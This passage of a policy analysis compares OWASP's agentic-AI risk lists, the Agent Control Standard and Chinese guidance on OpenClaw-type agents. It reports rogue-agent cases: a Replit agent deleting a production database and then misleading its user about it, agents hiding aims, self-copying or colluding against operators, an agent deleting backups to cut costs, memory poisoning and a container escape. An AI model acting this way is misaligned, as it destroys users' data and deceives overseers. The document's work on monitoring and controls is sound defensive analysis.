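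In one respect the list is stricter than Anthropic thinks reasonable. Sotiropoulos recommends approval for each action, while Anthropic told NIST that having a person approve every action would remove much of an agent's benefit. The two positions may be closer than they look, because software could give some of the approvals. The example for the ninth risk also shows the limits of human approval, because the clerk checked the payment but relied on an explanation from an agent whose memory an attacker had poisoned.

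The list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, justify it by real events. They write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that "These are not theoretical risks", but they name an incident for only six of the ten, with none for entries 3, 7, 8 and 9. At least one of the six was a security company's demonstration, in which the agent Auto-GPT ran a script from a web page and broke out of its container. The demonstration shows that the attack works, but not that criminals use it.

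### Rogue agents

The tenth entry concerns an agent's own conduct. OWASP's definition covers agents that "deviate from their intended behaviour" because of misconfiguration, prompt injection, problems with the model or compromised components. It doesn't require an attacker. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's guide to the entry, gives the example of an agent that has to minimise costs and deletes the company's backups because that is the most effective way. Other examples include agents that hide their aims, copy themselves or work together against their operators.

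Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding agent on the Replit platform that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. It then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

Velida, in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, quotes OWASP's seven guidelines for this risk. In outline, they are:

- Keep signed logs of everything agents do, in a form that nobody can alter.
- Run agents in sandboxes and separate zones, with least privilege.
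- Monitor their behaviour, for example with "watchdog" agents that look for collusion among the others.
- Have a kill switch and a way to revoke credentials immediately, and quarantine suspicious agents for study.
- Give each agent a cryptographic identity and a signed manifest of its expected tools, capabilities and goals, and check every action against the manifest.
- Test agents again at intervals with challenge tasks, and keep signing keys out of their reach.
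- Before a stopped agent returns to work, verify it and the software it depends on, and get a person's approval.

Will Velida, a software developer, tried to apply the guidelines to a side project, an assistant that answers questions about his health data. He kept logs, but an administrator could edit them. His kill switch disabled the agent's identity within seconds, but only after someone had noticed a problem and typed a command. He had no signed manifest, no repeated testing and no formal procedure for bringing the agent back. His best protection was simply that all twelve of the agent's tools could only read data, so it could not change or delete his records. A bank could probably follow all seven guidelines, but a small developer would struggle, even though many people from industry helped write them.

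Velida worried most that a new version of the underlying Claude model might behave differently, so he locked his assistant to one version to prevent changes he didn't know about. None of the seven guidelines calls for model developers to test for changes in behaviour or warn customers about them, so the person who runs the agent has to detect faults that may have started in another company's product.

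The manifest is the most ambitious idea in the guidelines, but it would catch some failures much more easily than others. Software can easily block a tool that isn't on the list. It would be harder to stop the agent in Anthropic's example that passed on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The calendar was a permitted tool, so the check would have to detect that this edit didn't serve the agent's declared goal.

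PointGuard describes the risk and then advertises its own product, which offers cryptographic identities for agents, signed behavioural manifests and emergency kill switches. This is nearly the wording of OWASP's guidelines. The match shows how quickly a vendor can turn a recommendation into a sales pitch, but it isn't evidence that a vendor wrote its product into the list, because PointGuard may have designed or described its product to fit the guidelines.

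The organisation that runs the agent also does all the checking. The guidelines provide a way to stop an agent, but they don't call for outside inspection or for reporting a rogue agent to an authority.

### The Agent Control Standard

The lists describe what can go wrong and what to do about it, but not how software should enforce the advice. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to specify this. It started as a separate open-source project, and OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation.

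As OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page explains, the standard defines how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks" and how safety policies work through them. A hook is a point at which the platform pauses and lets other software inspect what the agent is about to do. The policies are declarative, so an organisation writes down what it allows and leaves the enforcement to the software. Take an invented rule that an agent may not email anyone outside the company after opening a customer's file. Enforcement would work roughly like this:

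1. The agent opens a customer's file and later decides to email an outside address.
2. Before sending the email, the platform reaches a hook and passes the details to a program that holds the company's policies.
3. The program compares the planned email and the agent's earlier actions with the rule.
4. The platform blocks the email and records the attempt.

The company should be able to apply the same rule to agents from different suppliers. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* describes three layers: Instrument for policy enforcement, Trace for tracing, and Inspect for an up-to-date inventory of agents. According to TechIntelPro, contributors are also extending the hooks to coding agents, so a policy could apply when an agent edits a file or runs a command.

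ACS therefore intervenes before an action, whereas TRACE, the vendors' format for tamper-resistant records, helps an auditor afterwards. But ACS only works if someone has thought of the right rule. The rule in the example would not have stopped the agent that resigned on its user's behalf, because that email went to the user's own chief executive. ACS also depends on platforms adding the hooks, and nobody can force them to.

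Two people from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, coordinated the standard at its launch. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, helped create ACS, and Rock Lambros is the company's director of AI standards and governance. In its launch announcement on Business Wire, the initiative said that no single company owns or controls the specification. That is true of the text, since the licence lets anyone copy and change it, but Zenity has considerable influence on OWASP's AI work. Bargury sat on the review board for the agent list and co-leads OWASP's work on scoring AI vulnerabilities. Lambros belongs to the core team behind the agent list, though he ran his own security firm when it came out, and Cyber Security News names him as one of the two leaders of the 2026 list for language-model applications.

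Zenity's interest doesn't narrow the standard in this case. The standard asks platform makers to open their products to outside control, which creates extra work for them and lets security vendors connect to those products. Pillar Security, a founding contributor, explained that without a common standard, each security vendor builds controls inside its own perimeter that can't follow an agent between systems. Customers also gain, because they could change security suppliers without asking the platform maker for new connections. Okta's case for giving agents identities is similar.

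OWASP announced four new sponsors together with the standard. F5 and the AI security company WitnessAI joined at gold level, and Evoke Security and Mondoo at silver, though OWASP had already welcomed F5 as a sponsor in March. WitnessAI's chief executive praised ACS in the press release, but the standard already existed by then, so the timing doesn't suggest that the new sponsors had paid for influence over it.

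### Practitioners' votes and recorded incidents

OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, had always depended on practitioners' judgement about which risks matter most. For the 2026 edition, published in August, the project compared that judgement with a record of what had gone wrong. ReversingLabs, citing OWASP's document and its founder Steve Wilson, describes the method:

1. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI.
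2. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to read them. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 records, or 86%.
3. It combined the incident data with the practitioners' vote and gave the vote three-quarters of the weight.

Wilson said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to influence the ranking.

The votes and the data disagreed most clearly over prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners put it first for the third year in a row even though the databases contained relatively few cases. The votes and the data agreed best on "excessive agency", which means giving a system more access or freedom than it should have. Bargury pointed to this agreement in OWASP's press release. Excessive agency rose from sixth place in 2025 to third.

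"Improper output handling", in which an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it, fell the most, from fifth place to tenth, according to Invicti. The final ranking doesn't show whether votes or incidents caused the drop.

The weighting made the incident data a fairly weak check on expert judgement. The data could settle a close vote, but it was hard for it to overturn a strong opinion. Suppose, with invented scores, that prompt injection gets 100 points from voters and 20 from incidents, while another risk gets 70 from voters and 100 from incidents. Prompt injection still ranks higher, by 80 points to 77.5.

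The experts may well be right about prompt injection. A vulnerability database mainly records flaws in particular products, and a hijacked agent that uses its normal permissions may leave no flaw to record. Victims may not notice the attack, or may report only the resulting data leak, which a classifier could put in another category. But people who sell or work with defences against prompt injection hear about it constantly and may overrate it. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of undetected attacks, which nobody has.

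The list's main advice holds under either explanation. According to Cyber Security News, the guide tells teams to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit the consequences. A vendor of prompt filters would gain more from a claim that filters can solve the problem.

### Sponsor influence and OWASP's answer

The first reason to suspect sponsor influence is that the project is close to the market it writes about. OWASP lists the risks and also publishes a directory of commercial products that address them. On OWASP's *Industry Recognition* page, a Cisco vice-president praises an earlier version of the directory for helping customers find products that "map to and protect against the Top 10". In its March press release, OWASP (2026) named five former sponsors that larger companies had bought, including Lakera and Prompt Security, as evidence of its role in "shaping the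 AI security market". Measuring its success this way gives the project a reason to keep security vendors happy.

Media partnerships further blur the line between OWASP's guidance and commercial interests. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced in partnership with the project, quotes the chief executive of Pillar Security and presents Pillar's research as "a striking real-world example". The AI Exchange at OWASP, a sister project, lists taking part in developing security guidelines, standards and regulations as a benefit of sponsorship. This may be careless sales copy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that money and drafting are separate.

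OWASP responds that sponsorship "does not impact project governance". It stresses that anyone can take part without paying and that the list for agents went through public review. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention thousands of comments from national cybersecurity agencies, regulators, researchers and companies. The documents are free under a Creative Commons licence, so a government or a rival project can copy and change the text.

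Open participation and public review protect well against one company's attempt to favour its own product, because its competitors also read the drafts and have reason to object. They protect less well against an interest that all the vendors share, such as avoiding the question of whether to use an agent at all. Deployers and public bodies could raise that question during consultation, but most review board members work for companies that sell to organisations using agents.

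The texts give the charge only limited support. Much of the advice is free to follow, and the demand that agents get less access could even cost vendors sales. Sponsors' interests also don't explain the most obvious gaps very well. Security vendors would lose little if OWASP asked model developers to announce changes in their models' behaviour, and vendors that test AI systems would profit from a call for outside inspections. A better explanation may be that OWASP has no authority over anyone and writes for security staff, who can change how their own organisation runs an agent but not how another company trains a model.

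## The guide that CAICT wrote with seven companies

Unlike OWASP, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has a government behind it. It is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees China's telecoms and software industries. In April 2026, CAICT and seven companies published a guide to managing the risks of deploying agents like OpenClaw. All seven companies sell AI models, agents or cloud hosting, so most of the guide's authors had a commercial interest in how strict it was.

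### CAICT and its industry alliance

The guide came out through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). A group of institutions led by four central government bodies set up the alliance in October 2017. In *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, Luong and Arnold (2021) counted 511 companies among its 567 listed members, but found that the state dominated it, partly because state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up nearly half of its vice-chairs. By February 2026 the alliance had grown to 1,439 members, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

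CAICT and the alliance, AIIA, are so close that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes AIIA as part of CAICT. AIIA also has close ties to the ministry. Wei Kai, the first expert named in the guide, presented AIIA's latest annual report and is secretary general of the ministry's AI standards committee. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that AIIA, the committee and a third body plan to develop early drafts into formal industry standards. Wording from an alliance guide could therefore end up in a standard that carries more force than the guide.

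The guide lists eight organisations as its "main drafting units", the term for authors in Chinese standards and guides. They are CAICT, Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. AIIA also names 31 experts but not their employers, so outsiders can't tell who wrote which clause. The text mentions no sponsor, vote or public consultation.

### The Chinese market for OpenClaw

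The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) explains that OpenClaw is not an AI model. The user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw gives that model tools, a memory and a way of dividing a goal into smaller tasks. The software is free, but model companies charge for the tokens (small units of text) each task uses, and cloud companies can rent out the computer the agent runs on.

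In March 2026 nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its cloud engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Within weeks five large Chinese cloud providers offered OpenClaw or something similar, and China Innovation Watch reported that one Tencent Cloud service had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users. Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) found that the craze raised demand for cloud computing and tokens. Chinese models gained because they were cheap. The founder of one Chinese AI company told Caixin that two tasks cost about 1 yuan ($0.14) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one.

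At least five of the seven companies had introduced OpenClaw-type products or hosting by mid-March. 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper, listed Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax, and Huawei had just introduced an assistant called Xiaoyi Claw. The other two, iFlytek and StepFun, develop models that such agents can use. Some of the products were sold partly on their security. Headlines on DoNews' *openclaw* page advertise the sandbox and permission controls of Baidu's DuMate, launched on 22 March, and the four layers of protection in Tencent Cloud's ClawPro, launched on 2 April. The guide appeared about a week later.

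*OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the craze faded largely because the software was hard to use and consumed expensive tokens, and that by September the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China. But similar agents from Chinese companies kept spreading, and the guide covers those too. It applies to the original OpenClaw, modified versions and any similar agent that a company has developed itself. A guide limited to Steinberger's software would have left out many of the drafters' own products. On this point the guide is broader than the narrowing hypothesis predicts.

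### Who does what at each stage

AIIA divides the duties between the provider and the "using party", which corresponds to the deployer and can be a company or an individual. The duties cover an agent's deployment, use and shutdown. An appendix turns them into a 52-item checklist that each side uses to check its own work.

| Stage | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 8 items, such as grading the risk, choosing local or cloud hosting and checking the provider's settings | 16 items, such as explaining the risks, limiting the agent's access and setting up logs |
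| Use | 6 items, such as reviewing permissions, approving high-risk actions and preparing for emergencies | 7 items, such as announcing updates, repairing flaws and supplying monitoring tools |
| Shutdown | 8 items, such as exporting data, cancelling credentials and keeping logs | 7 items, such as erasing the service, releasing cloud resources and supporting audits |
| Total | 22 | 30 |

Suppose a small accounting firm rents a hosted agent to sort invoices. Before starting, the firm decides which records the agent may see and estimates how much harm a mistake could do. The provider sets the permissions to match, and the firm checks that they go no further than the job needs. While the agent is running, the firm reviews the permissions every month or quarter, withdraws any that are no longer needed and has someone approve payments. The provider announces important updates and lets the firm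 return to an earlier version. When the firm stops using the agent, it saves its data, cancels every key and tries an old one to check that it no longer works. The provider deletes whatever is left on its servers.

The guide gives 30 of its 52 items to providers, which suggests that the vendors who helped write it were not trying to pass the work to their customers. The count is a rough measure, since "grade the risk" may take a bank months and publishing a change log may take a provider an hour. A person who installs OpenClaw on a laptop may also have no provider, in which case nobody carries out those 30 items. It may be unclear, too, whether Tencent became the provider for the people who queued there to have an engineer install the free software.

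The provider's items also partly fill a gap in OWASP's guidelines on rogue agents, which don't recommend warning deployers when the underlying model changes. Under the Chinese guide, providers should tell deployers about security patches, anything that affects compatibility and major changes in function, though a subtle change in behaviour might not count as major. Providers should also assess the safety of the model they use, including any retrained version, and manage its versions so that they can quickly return to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

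### The demanding provisions

Providers may not switch on high-risk tools by default, and a person must confirm what those tools do. Deployers draw up a list of high-risk actions and name the people who can approve them. AIIA's examples are changing or deleting important files, transferring money and sending out sensitive data. These rules are less strict than the approval for each action that Sotiropoulos recommends for OWASP's list, but they still interrupt the automation that the drafting companies sell. Much depends on what the deployer lists. The agent that resigned on its user's behalf, for example, would have needed approval only if sending email had been on the list.

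The guide requires deployers to keep key logs for at least six months and protect them from changes, deletion and overwriting. The six-month minimum adds little for companies, because China's Cybersecurity Law already sets the same one for network operators. Once a deployer stops using the service, the provider has to irreversibly erase it and its data. A deployer who forgets to export the logs first, which is more likely for an individual than a firm, could lose the only record of what the agent did.

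Under the guide, providers that find a vulnerability should promptly report it to the ministry's database of flaws in AI products and tell their customers. Chinese rules on network products already require similar reports, so the companies conceded less here than it might seem. The duty also covers only flaws. It wouldn't apply if an agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted a client's files while the software worked as designed. The guide lists this kind of failure among its risks, noting that the user's words, the model's interpretation and the tools' actions don't always match. But it doesn't require anyone to report such failures to the authorities. It asks only for an internal emergency plan, in which an administrator stops the agent, cancels its credentials and isolates the machines it runs on.

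Providers should also commit to deadlines for repairing or mitigating vulnerabilities, set according to each vulnerability's severity. The guide sets no deadlines itself, so one company could promise two days and another two months. The vendors' own SAFE proposal is more specific, because it gives members a fixed period to report on their repairs. A customer could still compare providers' promises before buying, and hold a provider to its promise if the contract includes it.

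The guide is most thorough on shutdown. The provider has to stop every process, close every network port and delete servers, databases and stored files along with their backups. If it can't cancel the agent's access to another company's service, it has to give the user step-by-step instructions, because an access key left active can let an attacker into someone's email long after the agent is removed. Gordon reported that engineers who charged 500 yuan ($72) to install OpenClaw would also remove it for a fee, so there was some demand for help with removal.

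Tencent's closure of QClaw, an agent that people control through the messaging app WeChat, will be an early case. According to 钛媒体's *小龙虾，散场了*, Tencent announced on 24 September that QClaw would stop running on 24 December 2026. *QClaw 停运* (奇点湃, 2026) says users can move their data to WorkBuddy, another Tencent agent. Three months' notice and a way to migrate are roughly what the guide calls for when a provider ends support for a version. But the duty to erase everything begins when the deployer decides to stop, so it is less clear what a provider owes to people who have forgotten they ever had an account.

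### Isolation and self-checks

Isolation means running an agent in a separate environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, so that it can't reach the rest of the computer. The guide tells providers to include isolation in their deployment plans "according to actual need". Official guidance published on 22 March was stricter. CGTN's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026) reports that it advised ordinary users to keep OpenClaw strictly isolated and off their everyday work computers. The official guidance was also advice, so the AIIA guide's voluntary status doesn't explain its softer wording.

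Commercial interest doesn't explain the phrase "according to actual need" very well either. Baidu sold isolation as a feature, both in DuMate and in DuClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a separate cloud environment. A strict rule would have helped it win over people who install the software themselves. Huawei's interest was probably different, because its assistant works across a customer's devices, edits documents and answers email, and strict isolation would interfere with those tasks. The phrase may simply be wording that both companies could accept. It also weakens the guide less than it seems to, since a later item tells providers to limit what the agent can reach through virtual environments, directory permissions and similar means, without the same qualification.

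The lack of external verification is harder to explain away. Providers and deployers check themselves against the list, and nobody else has to look at the result. Outsiders have only minor roles. Where sensitive data is involved, providers should prefer outside interfaces with a security certificate, and after a shutdown they have to give auditors evidence if asked. Neither provision requires anyone to test the agent before people rely on it.

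At least one organisation in China, CAICT, could have done such tests. It regularly assesses companies' products, and TechNode's *Xiaomi miclaw becomes one of the first to pass China's CAICT mobile* (2026) reported on 20 April that a phone agent from Xiaomi had passed a CAICT evaluation of OpenClaw-type assistants. The report describes what the agent can do and mentions no security tests, so the evaluation may have had little to do with safety. Still, CAICT had the staff and a reason to want more of this work. The companies would have borne the cost and the risk of failing, so if either side's interests kept outside tests out of the guide, it was more likely the companies' interests.

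However, the decision may have come earlier, and from elsewhere. AIIA first promised the guide on 12 March as a service for its members, and Coinlive's report of that announcement already mentions self-assessment. AIIA had also published texts before in which companies police themselves. In December 2024 it released voluntary safety commitments, whose signatories included Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). At AIIA's meeting in February 2026, an official from the ministry named stronger industry self-regulation among its priorities. So the state also wanted companies to check themselves, at least for the time being, and a text written by CAICT alone might have looked much the same.

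### Responsibility and the choice of controls

In its definitions, AIIA gives individual users "direct responsibility" for how they use an agent, the security of their data and the consequences. Companies that deploy agents are responsible for results and potential risks. Providers have to keep the platform stable, secure and traceable, but the guide doesn't hold them responsible for harm in the same way.

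This clause serves the drafters more clearly than any other. Some of the people who queued at Tencent were students and retirees, and few of them could have recognised a planted instruction or judged whether a plug-in was safe. If an attack made an agent resign on behalf of one of them, the guide would place the consequences on the user, who can't repair the weakness that allowed it. The clause can't be explained by the guide being voluntary, since voluntary guidance can divide responsibility between user and provider or leave it to the law. The guide also offers no way to complain or get compensation.

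The clause has limited legal effect because an industry guide can't change Chinese liability law, and a court would look first at the statutes and the contract. But the guide also tells providers to inform users of both sides' rights and responsibilities through user agreements and similar documents, which providers normally write themselves. A company could cite the guide in a dispute as evidence that its terms followed industry practice.

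It is reasonable to put some responsibility on users, because only they know what they have connected to the agent, and someone who ignores a clear warning before approving a payment should bear part of the loss. But the guide makes no exception for a hidden flaw or for a user who followed all the advice. No earlier draft is available, so we can't tell whether a company asked for this wording or whether it was copied from a common phrase in user agreements.

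The guide's closing section leaves the parties to choose suitable controls "according to their own actual circumstances". The explanation that the guide is voluntary works best here, because the same text addresses a person with one laptop and a bank with thousands of employees, and nobody could sensibly apply all 52 items to both. But the guide could have set a short minimum for everyone, such as human confirmation of payments, and left the rest open. Without a minimum, a company can adopt the cheapest items and still say that it uses the guide. Letting the parties choose also makes the strong verbs elsewhere in the guide less important. One item uses a Chinese word for "should" about keeping an internal whitelist, but the checklist drops the word, which suggests that the drafters did not choose their verbs very carefully.

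The guide also doesn't rule out any use of agents. Deployers grade the risk of a task and identify the laws that apply, but no grade means that they shouldn't use an agent. This suits companies that sell agents and tokens. It also suits the ministry, whose representative said at the AIIA meeting where the guide was released that deepening the use of AI in industry was a priority. The company authors didn't need to argue for this omission, because the state author also wants agents to spread.

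### CAICT's other texts on agents

Comparing the guide with a CAICT text written without companies would separate these explanations better, but CAICT usually works with industry. In May 2026 it launched a protocol for secure interaction between agents. GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute, together with the industry, initiated the* (2026) lists the protocol's other authors as China Telecom, China Unicom, ZTE, iFlytek, Tencent, Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen. iFlytek, Tencent and Huawei also drafted the AIIA guide. A technical protocol tells programs how to communicate, so one wouldn't expect it to specify who compensates a user.

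A closer comparison is a guide to grading the security of AI assistants, which CAICT and Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, released with other organisations in June 2026. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes the guide's five security levels and its assessment methods, which include penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guide requires human review for agents that handle money and bars medical agents from replacing a licensed doctor's judgement. Both rules are firmer than the AIIA guide's provisions on the same subjects, and the grading guide shows that a non-binding Chinese text can include both security tests and limits on use. It is unclear whether an outsider has to carry out the tests. Xinhuanet's article doesn't give the full list of drafters, so some of the same companies may have taken part.

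Xinhuanet, a state news organisation, had an interest of its own. Its article stresses that assistants need an authoritative knowledge base and recommends the news agency's content as a source for one. This requirement matches its author's product as closely as any in the vendors' own frameworks.

In November CAICT joined Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others in a self-discipline convention on agents, with 20 founding organisations according to 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The convention includes a commitment to protect users' rights, which the April guide treats mainly as a matter of telling people about the risks. DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) notes that the convention isn't binding and that its effect will depend on whether companies follow it.

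CAICT's work on a security standard for AI devices, which also covers agents, provides the best evidence of what companies ask for. One of CAICT's own laboratories wrote the draft, and companies commented on it at a meeting on 15 April 2026. CAICT reports that experts from Apple, Samsung, Tencent, Honor and other companies discussed the balance between security and user experience, room for different technical approaches, and who is responsible for each security function. CAICT doesn't say which changes they wanted or whether it accepted them. But the AIIA guide is most favourable to its authors on that same division of responsibility, so companies evidently care about it even when someone else writes the draft.

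## Chinese government warnings and TC260's agent guides

CAICT wrote its OpenClaw guide with seven companies and published it through the industry alliance AIIA. It was one of several Chinese texts on the software in spring 2026. In March alone, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, the national computer emergency team and the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, all warned about OpenClaw or advised on its use. These texts can be compared unusually closely with the guide because they cover the same product in the same country within a few weeks, although the comparison is imperfect because TC260 also drafts with companies.

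### How TC260 works

TC260 is a technical committee of the Standardization Administration of China. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the agenda for the committee's spring meeting published by SESEC (2026). The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the committee's secretariat.

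Companies, including foreign ones, can join TC260's working groups. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the committee set up a group on AI security at the spring meeting, chaired by the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group's 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Members discuss proposals and drafts but don't automatically become drafting units.

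Chinese national standards have three ranks: mandatory ("GB"), recommended ("GB/T") and technical guidance ("GB/Z"). Practice guides rank below all three and are not binding by themselves. TC260's secretariat organises and issues them to explain laws and standards or to respond to a current problem, so they can appear quickly.

A practice guide can still gain authority later. In March 2026 the secretariat published a draft guide on internet-connected home cameras. The guide serves as the basis for testing in a planned government labelling scheme. Within weeks a working group was discussing a national standard that builds on the draft. A company that helps draft a practice guide may therefore be writing the first version of a more authoritative document.

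### Who drafted the January 2026 guide

TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide on using AI safely in any industry, lists a mix of 22 drafting units and ends the list with "etc.", so there may be more. It doesn't explain how the secretariat chose them.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public institutes, data centres and laboratories | 14 | CESI, the national computer emergency team, the education ministry's information centre |
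| State-owned banks | 2 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |
| Technology companies | 6 | Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Xiaomi, Kuaishou, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) |

The two banks and five of the public bodies (those serving broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management) come from sectors that use AI more than they build it. Deployers therefore slightly outnumber technology companies. Neither the AIIA guide's eight drafting units nor OWASP's review board for its agent list included any deployers. Several of the other public bodies test products as their main work, so they have an interest in texts that call for tests.

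The January draft covers AI in general and has no separate rules for agents, but it contains several obligations that the AIIA guide lacks. Organisations should first judge whether using AI for a task is necessary and reasonable. They should then grade the risk on a five-level scale, and every organisation that builds or runs the system needs a security rating at least as high as that grade. An organisation that falls short has to improve or be replaced by another. Their plan should also include an emergency shutdown and a way for people to take over with one click.

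The draft also encourages organisations to prepare "unconditional" relief for serious accidents that endanger people's safety, and to pay it immediately, without waiting to establish fault. The stated reason is that AI systems are hard to explain and sometimes make things up, which makes responsibility difficult to determine. The draft doesn't require this relief, and the provision wouldn't help someone whose agent lost them money or a job. But six technology companies put their names to the draft, so having vendors among the authors doesn't by itself keep such a clause out. They may have accepted it more easily because it applies mainly to products like self-driving cars or robots, which most of the AIIA guide's authors don't sell as their main business.

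One clause in the draft says that organisations "应宜" be able to shut a system down in a major incident, which puts the Chinese words for "shall" and "should" next to each other. This could be a typing error, or the drafters may have changed the strength of the clause and forgotten to delete the old verb.

Huawei is the only company that both texts name as a drafting unit. One name also appears in both lists of individual experts, but neither list gives employers, so it could belong to two different people. A TC260 research report on industrial robots from March 2026 names no companies. It credits CESI, a university, a certification centre and a laboratory, among others, but it sets no requirements, so companies had less reason to want a part in it.

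### Official warnings in March 2026

The official texts on OpenClaw appeared in this order. The AIIA guide is included for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Issuer | Companies among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Six dos and six don'ts | The industry ministry's platform for sharing information on cyber threats | None credited |
| 13 March | Risk alert | A centre under the Ministry of Public Security | None credited |
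| 22 March | Guidance for users, companies, cloud providers and developers | The national computer emergency team (CNCERT) and the Cyber Security Association of China | None credited, but the association has company members |
| 31 March | Draft practice guide on OpenClaw-type agents | TC260 | Likely, judging by the January draft |
| April | Guide to deploying OpenClaw-type agents | AIIA | Seven named |
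| 1 July | Final practice guide on agents in general | TC260 | Likely, judging by the January draft |

The warnings responded to an immediate problem with OpenClaw's default settings. According to a notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, older versions accepted connections on every network address of a computer, rather than only from the computer itself. The notice cites monitoring data that counted more than 340,000 installations exposed to the internet. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that, according to the Ministry of Public Security's centre, remote access required no authentication and the software might store access keys and chat records as plain text. A stranger who found an exposed computer could therefore connect to it and perhaps read the keys to the owner's other accounts.

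The university also warned against paying strangers to install OpenClaw, because an installer could leave malicious software behind or copy the owner's keys.

Besides attacks, the public security centre's alert warned that an agent may exceed its permissions while carrying out a task, ignore the user's instructions or delete data. Anthropic asked NIST to cover similar failures. An earlier warning from CNCERT concentrated on attackers. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), CNCERT said that weak default settings and high-level permissions together let attackers take over a computer by manipulating the agent, with particular risks for finance and energy.

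The guidance of 22 March turned these warnings into advice for different groups. It advised ordinary users to isolate OpenClaw, run it without administrator rights, install updates and keep private or sensitive data away from it. According to CGTN, it advised cloud providers to assess and harden the machines they rent out, add security tools and protect their supply chains. Tencent Cloud, one such provider, helped to write the AIIA guide soon afterwards.

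### From TC260's draft to its final guide

TC260 published its own draft nine days later and took comments until 15 April. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) describes the draft's measures for installing, configuring, using and removing agents, and its rules on cloud security and the supply chain. The draft was meant for individuals and organisations that deploy open-source agents. It included guidance for organisations on "shadow agents", which employees install without approval. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) lists this problem first in its summary, probably because a company can't limit the access of an agent it doesn't know about.

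The draft excluded commercial systems, which would have left out most of the OpenClaw-type products that Chinese companies were selling, such as Baidu's DuClaw. The AIIA guide, written mostly by vendors, covered agents that companies had developed themselves, so the state committee's draft was narrower on this point. The exclusion might have suited any vendors who took part, but there is also an innocent explanation. People who install free software often have no provider to turn to, so they needed advice most urgently, and Chinese law already regulates companies that offer AI services to the public.

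The final guide, which TC260 released 11 weeks after the comment period ended, is broader. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) describes its subject as agents that use large models, and the name OpenClaw no longer appears in the title. The stages also changed:

| | Draft of 31 March | Final guide of 1 July |
|---|---|---|
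| Agents covered | Open-source agents like OpenClaw | Agents that use large models |
| Commercial systems | Excluded | No exclusion reported |
| Stages | Installation, configuration, use, removal | Assessment, preparation, deployment, use, suspension |

The most important addition is the assessment stage. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), an agent must undergo a security assessment before use, and its owner must harden it before deployment. The draft may also have included some kind of assessment, but the final guide makes it a separate first step. MLex doesn't say who carries out the assessment, and if the organisation that wants the agent can do it itself, it still isn't external verification.

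If companies took part in the drafting or sent comments, they didn't prevent TC260 from covering more products. Some may have welcomed the change, because a company that sells a hosted agent with security features gains when the same rules apply to free software and to its rivals. Small developers might have preferred the exclusion.

Both versions mainly address the people and organisations that deploy agents. *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, by USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China, confirms this for the final version. TC260 writes separate guides for different groups, so this guide's focus on deployers does not by itself show that TC260 is moving duties away from providers. Its July drafts address companies that provide agents, tools and AI browsers, and USITO reports that a guide of 24 August gives individual users advice on AI services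 in general.

### Three sets of rules for the same software

The differences between the advice of 22 March, TC260's final guide and the AIIA guide are clearest in their answers to the same questions. In the first column, the answers on location and data are those for ordinary users.

| Question | CNCERT and the association | TC260's final guide | AIIA guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where may an agent run? | On a separate device, virtual machine or container, but not on an everyday work computer | On a system that the owner has hardened first | On the deployer's own machines, in the cloud or both, with isolation "according to actual need" |
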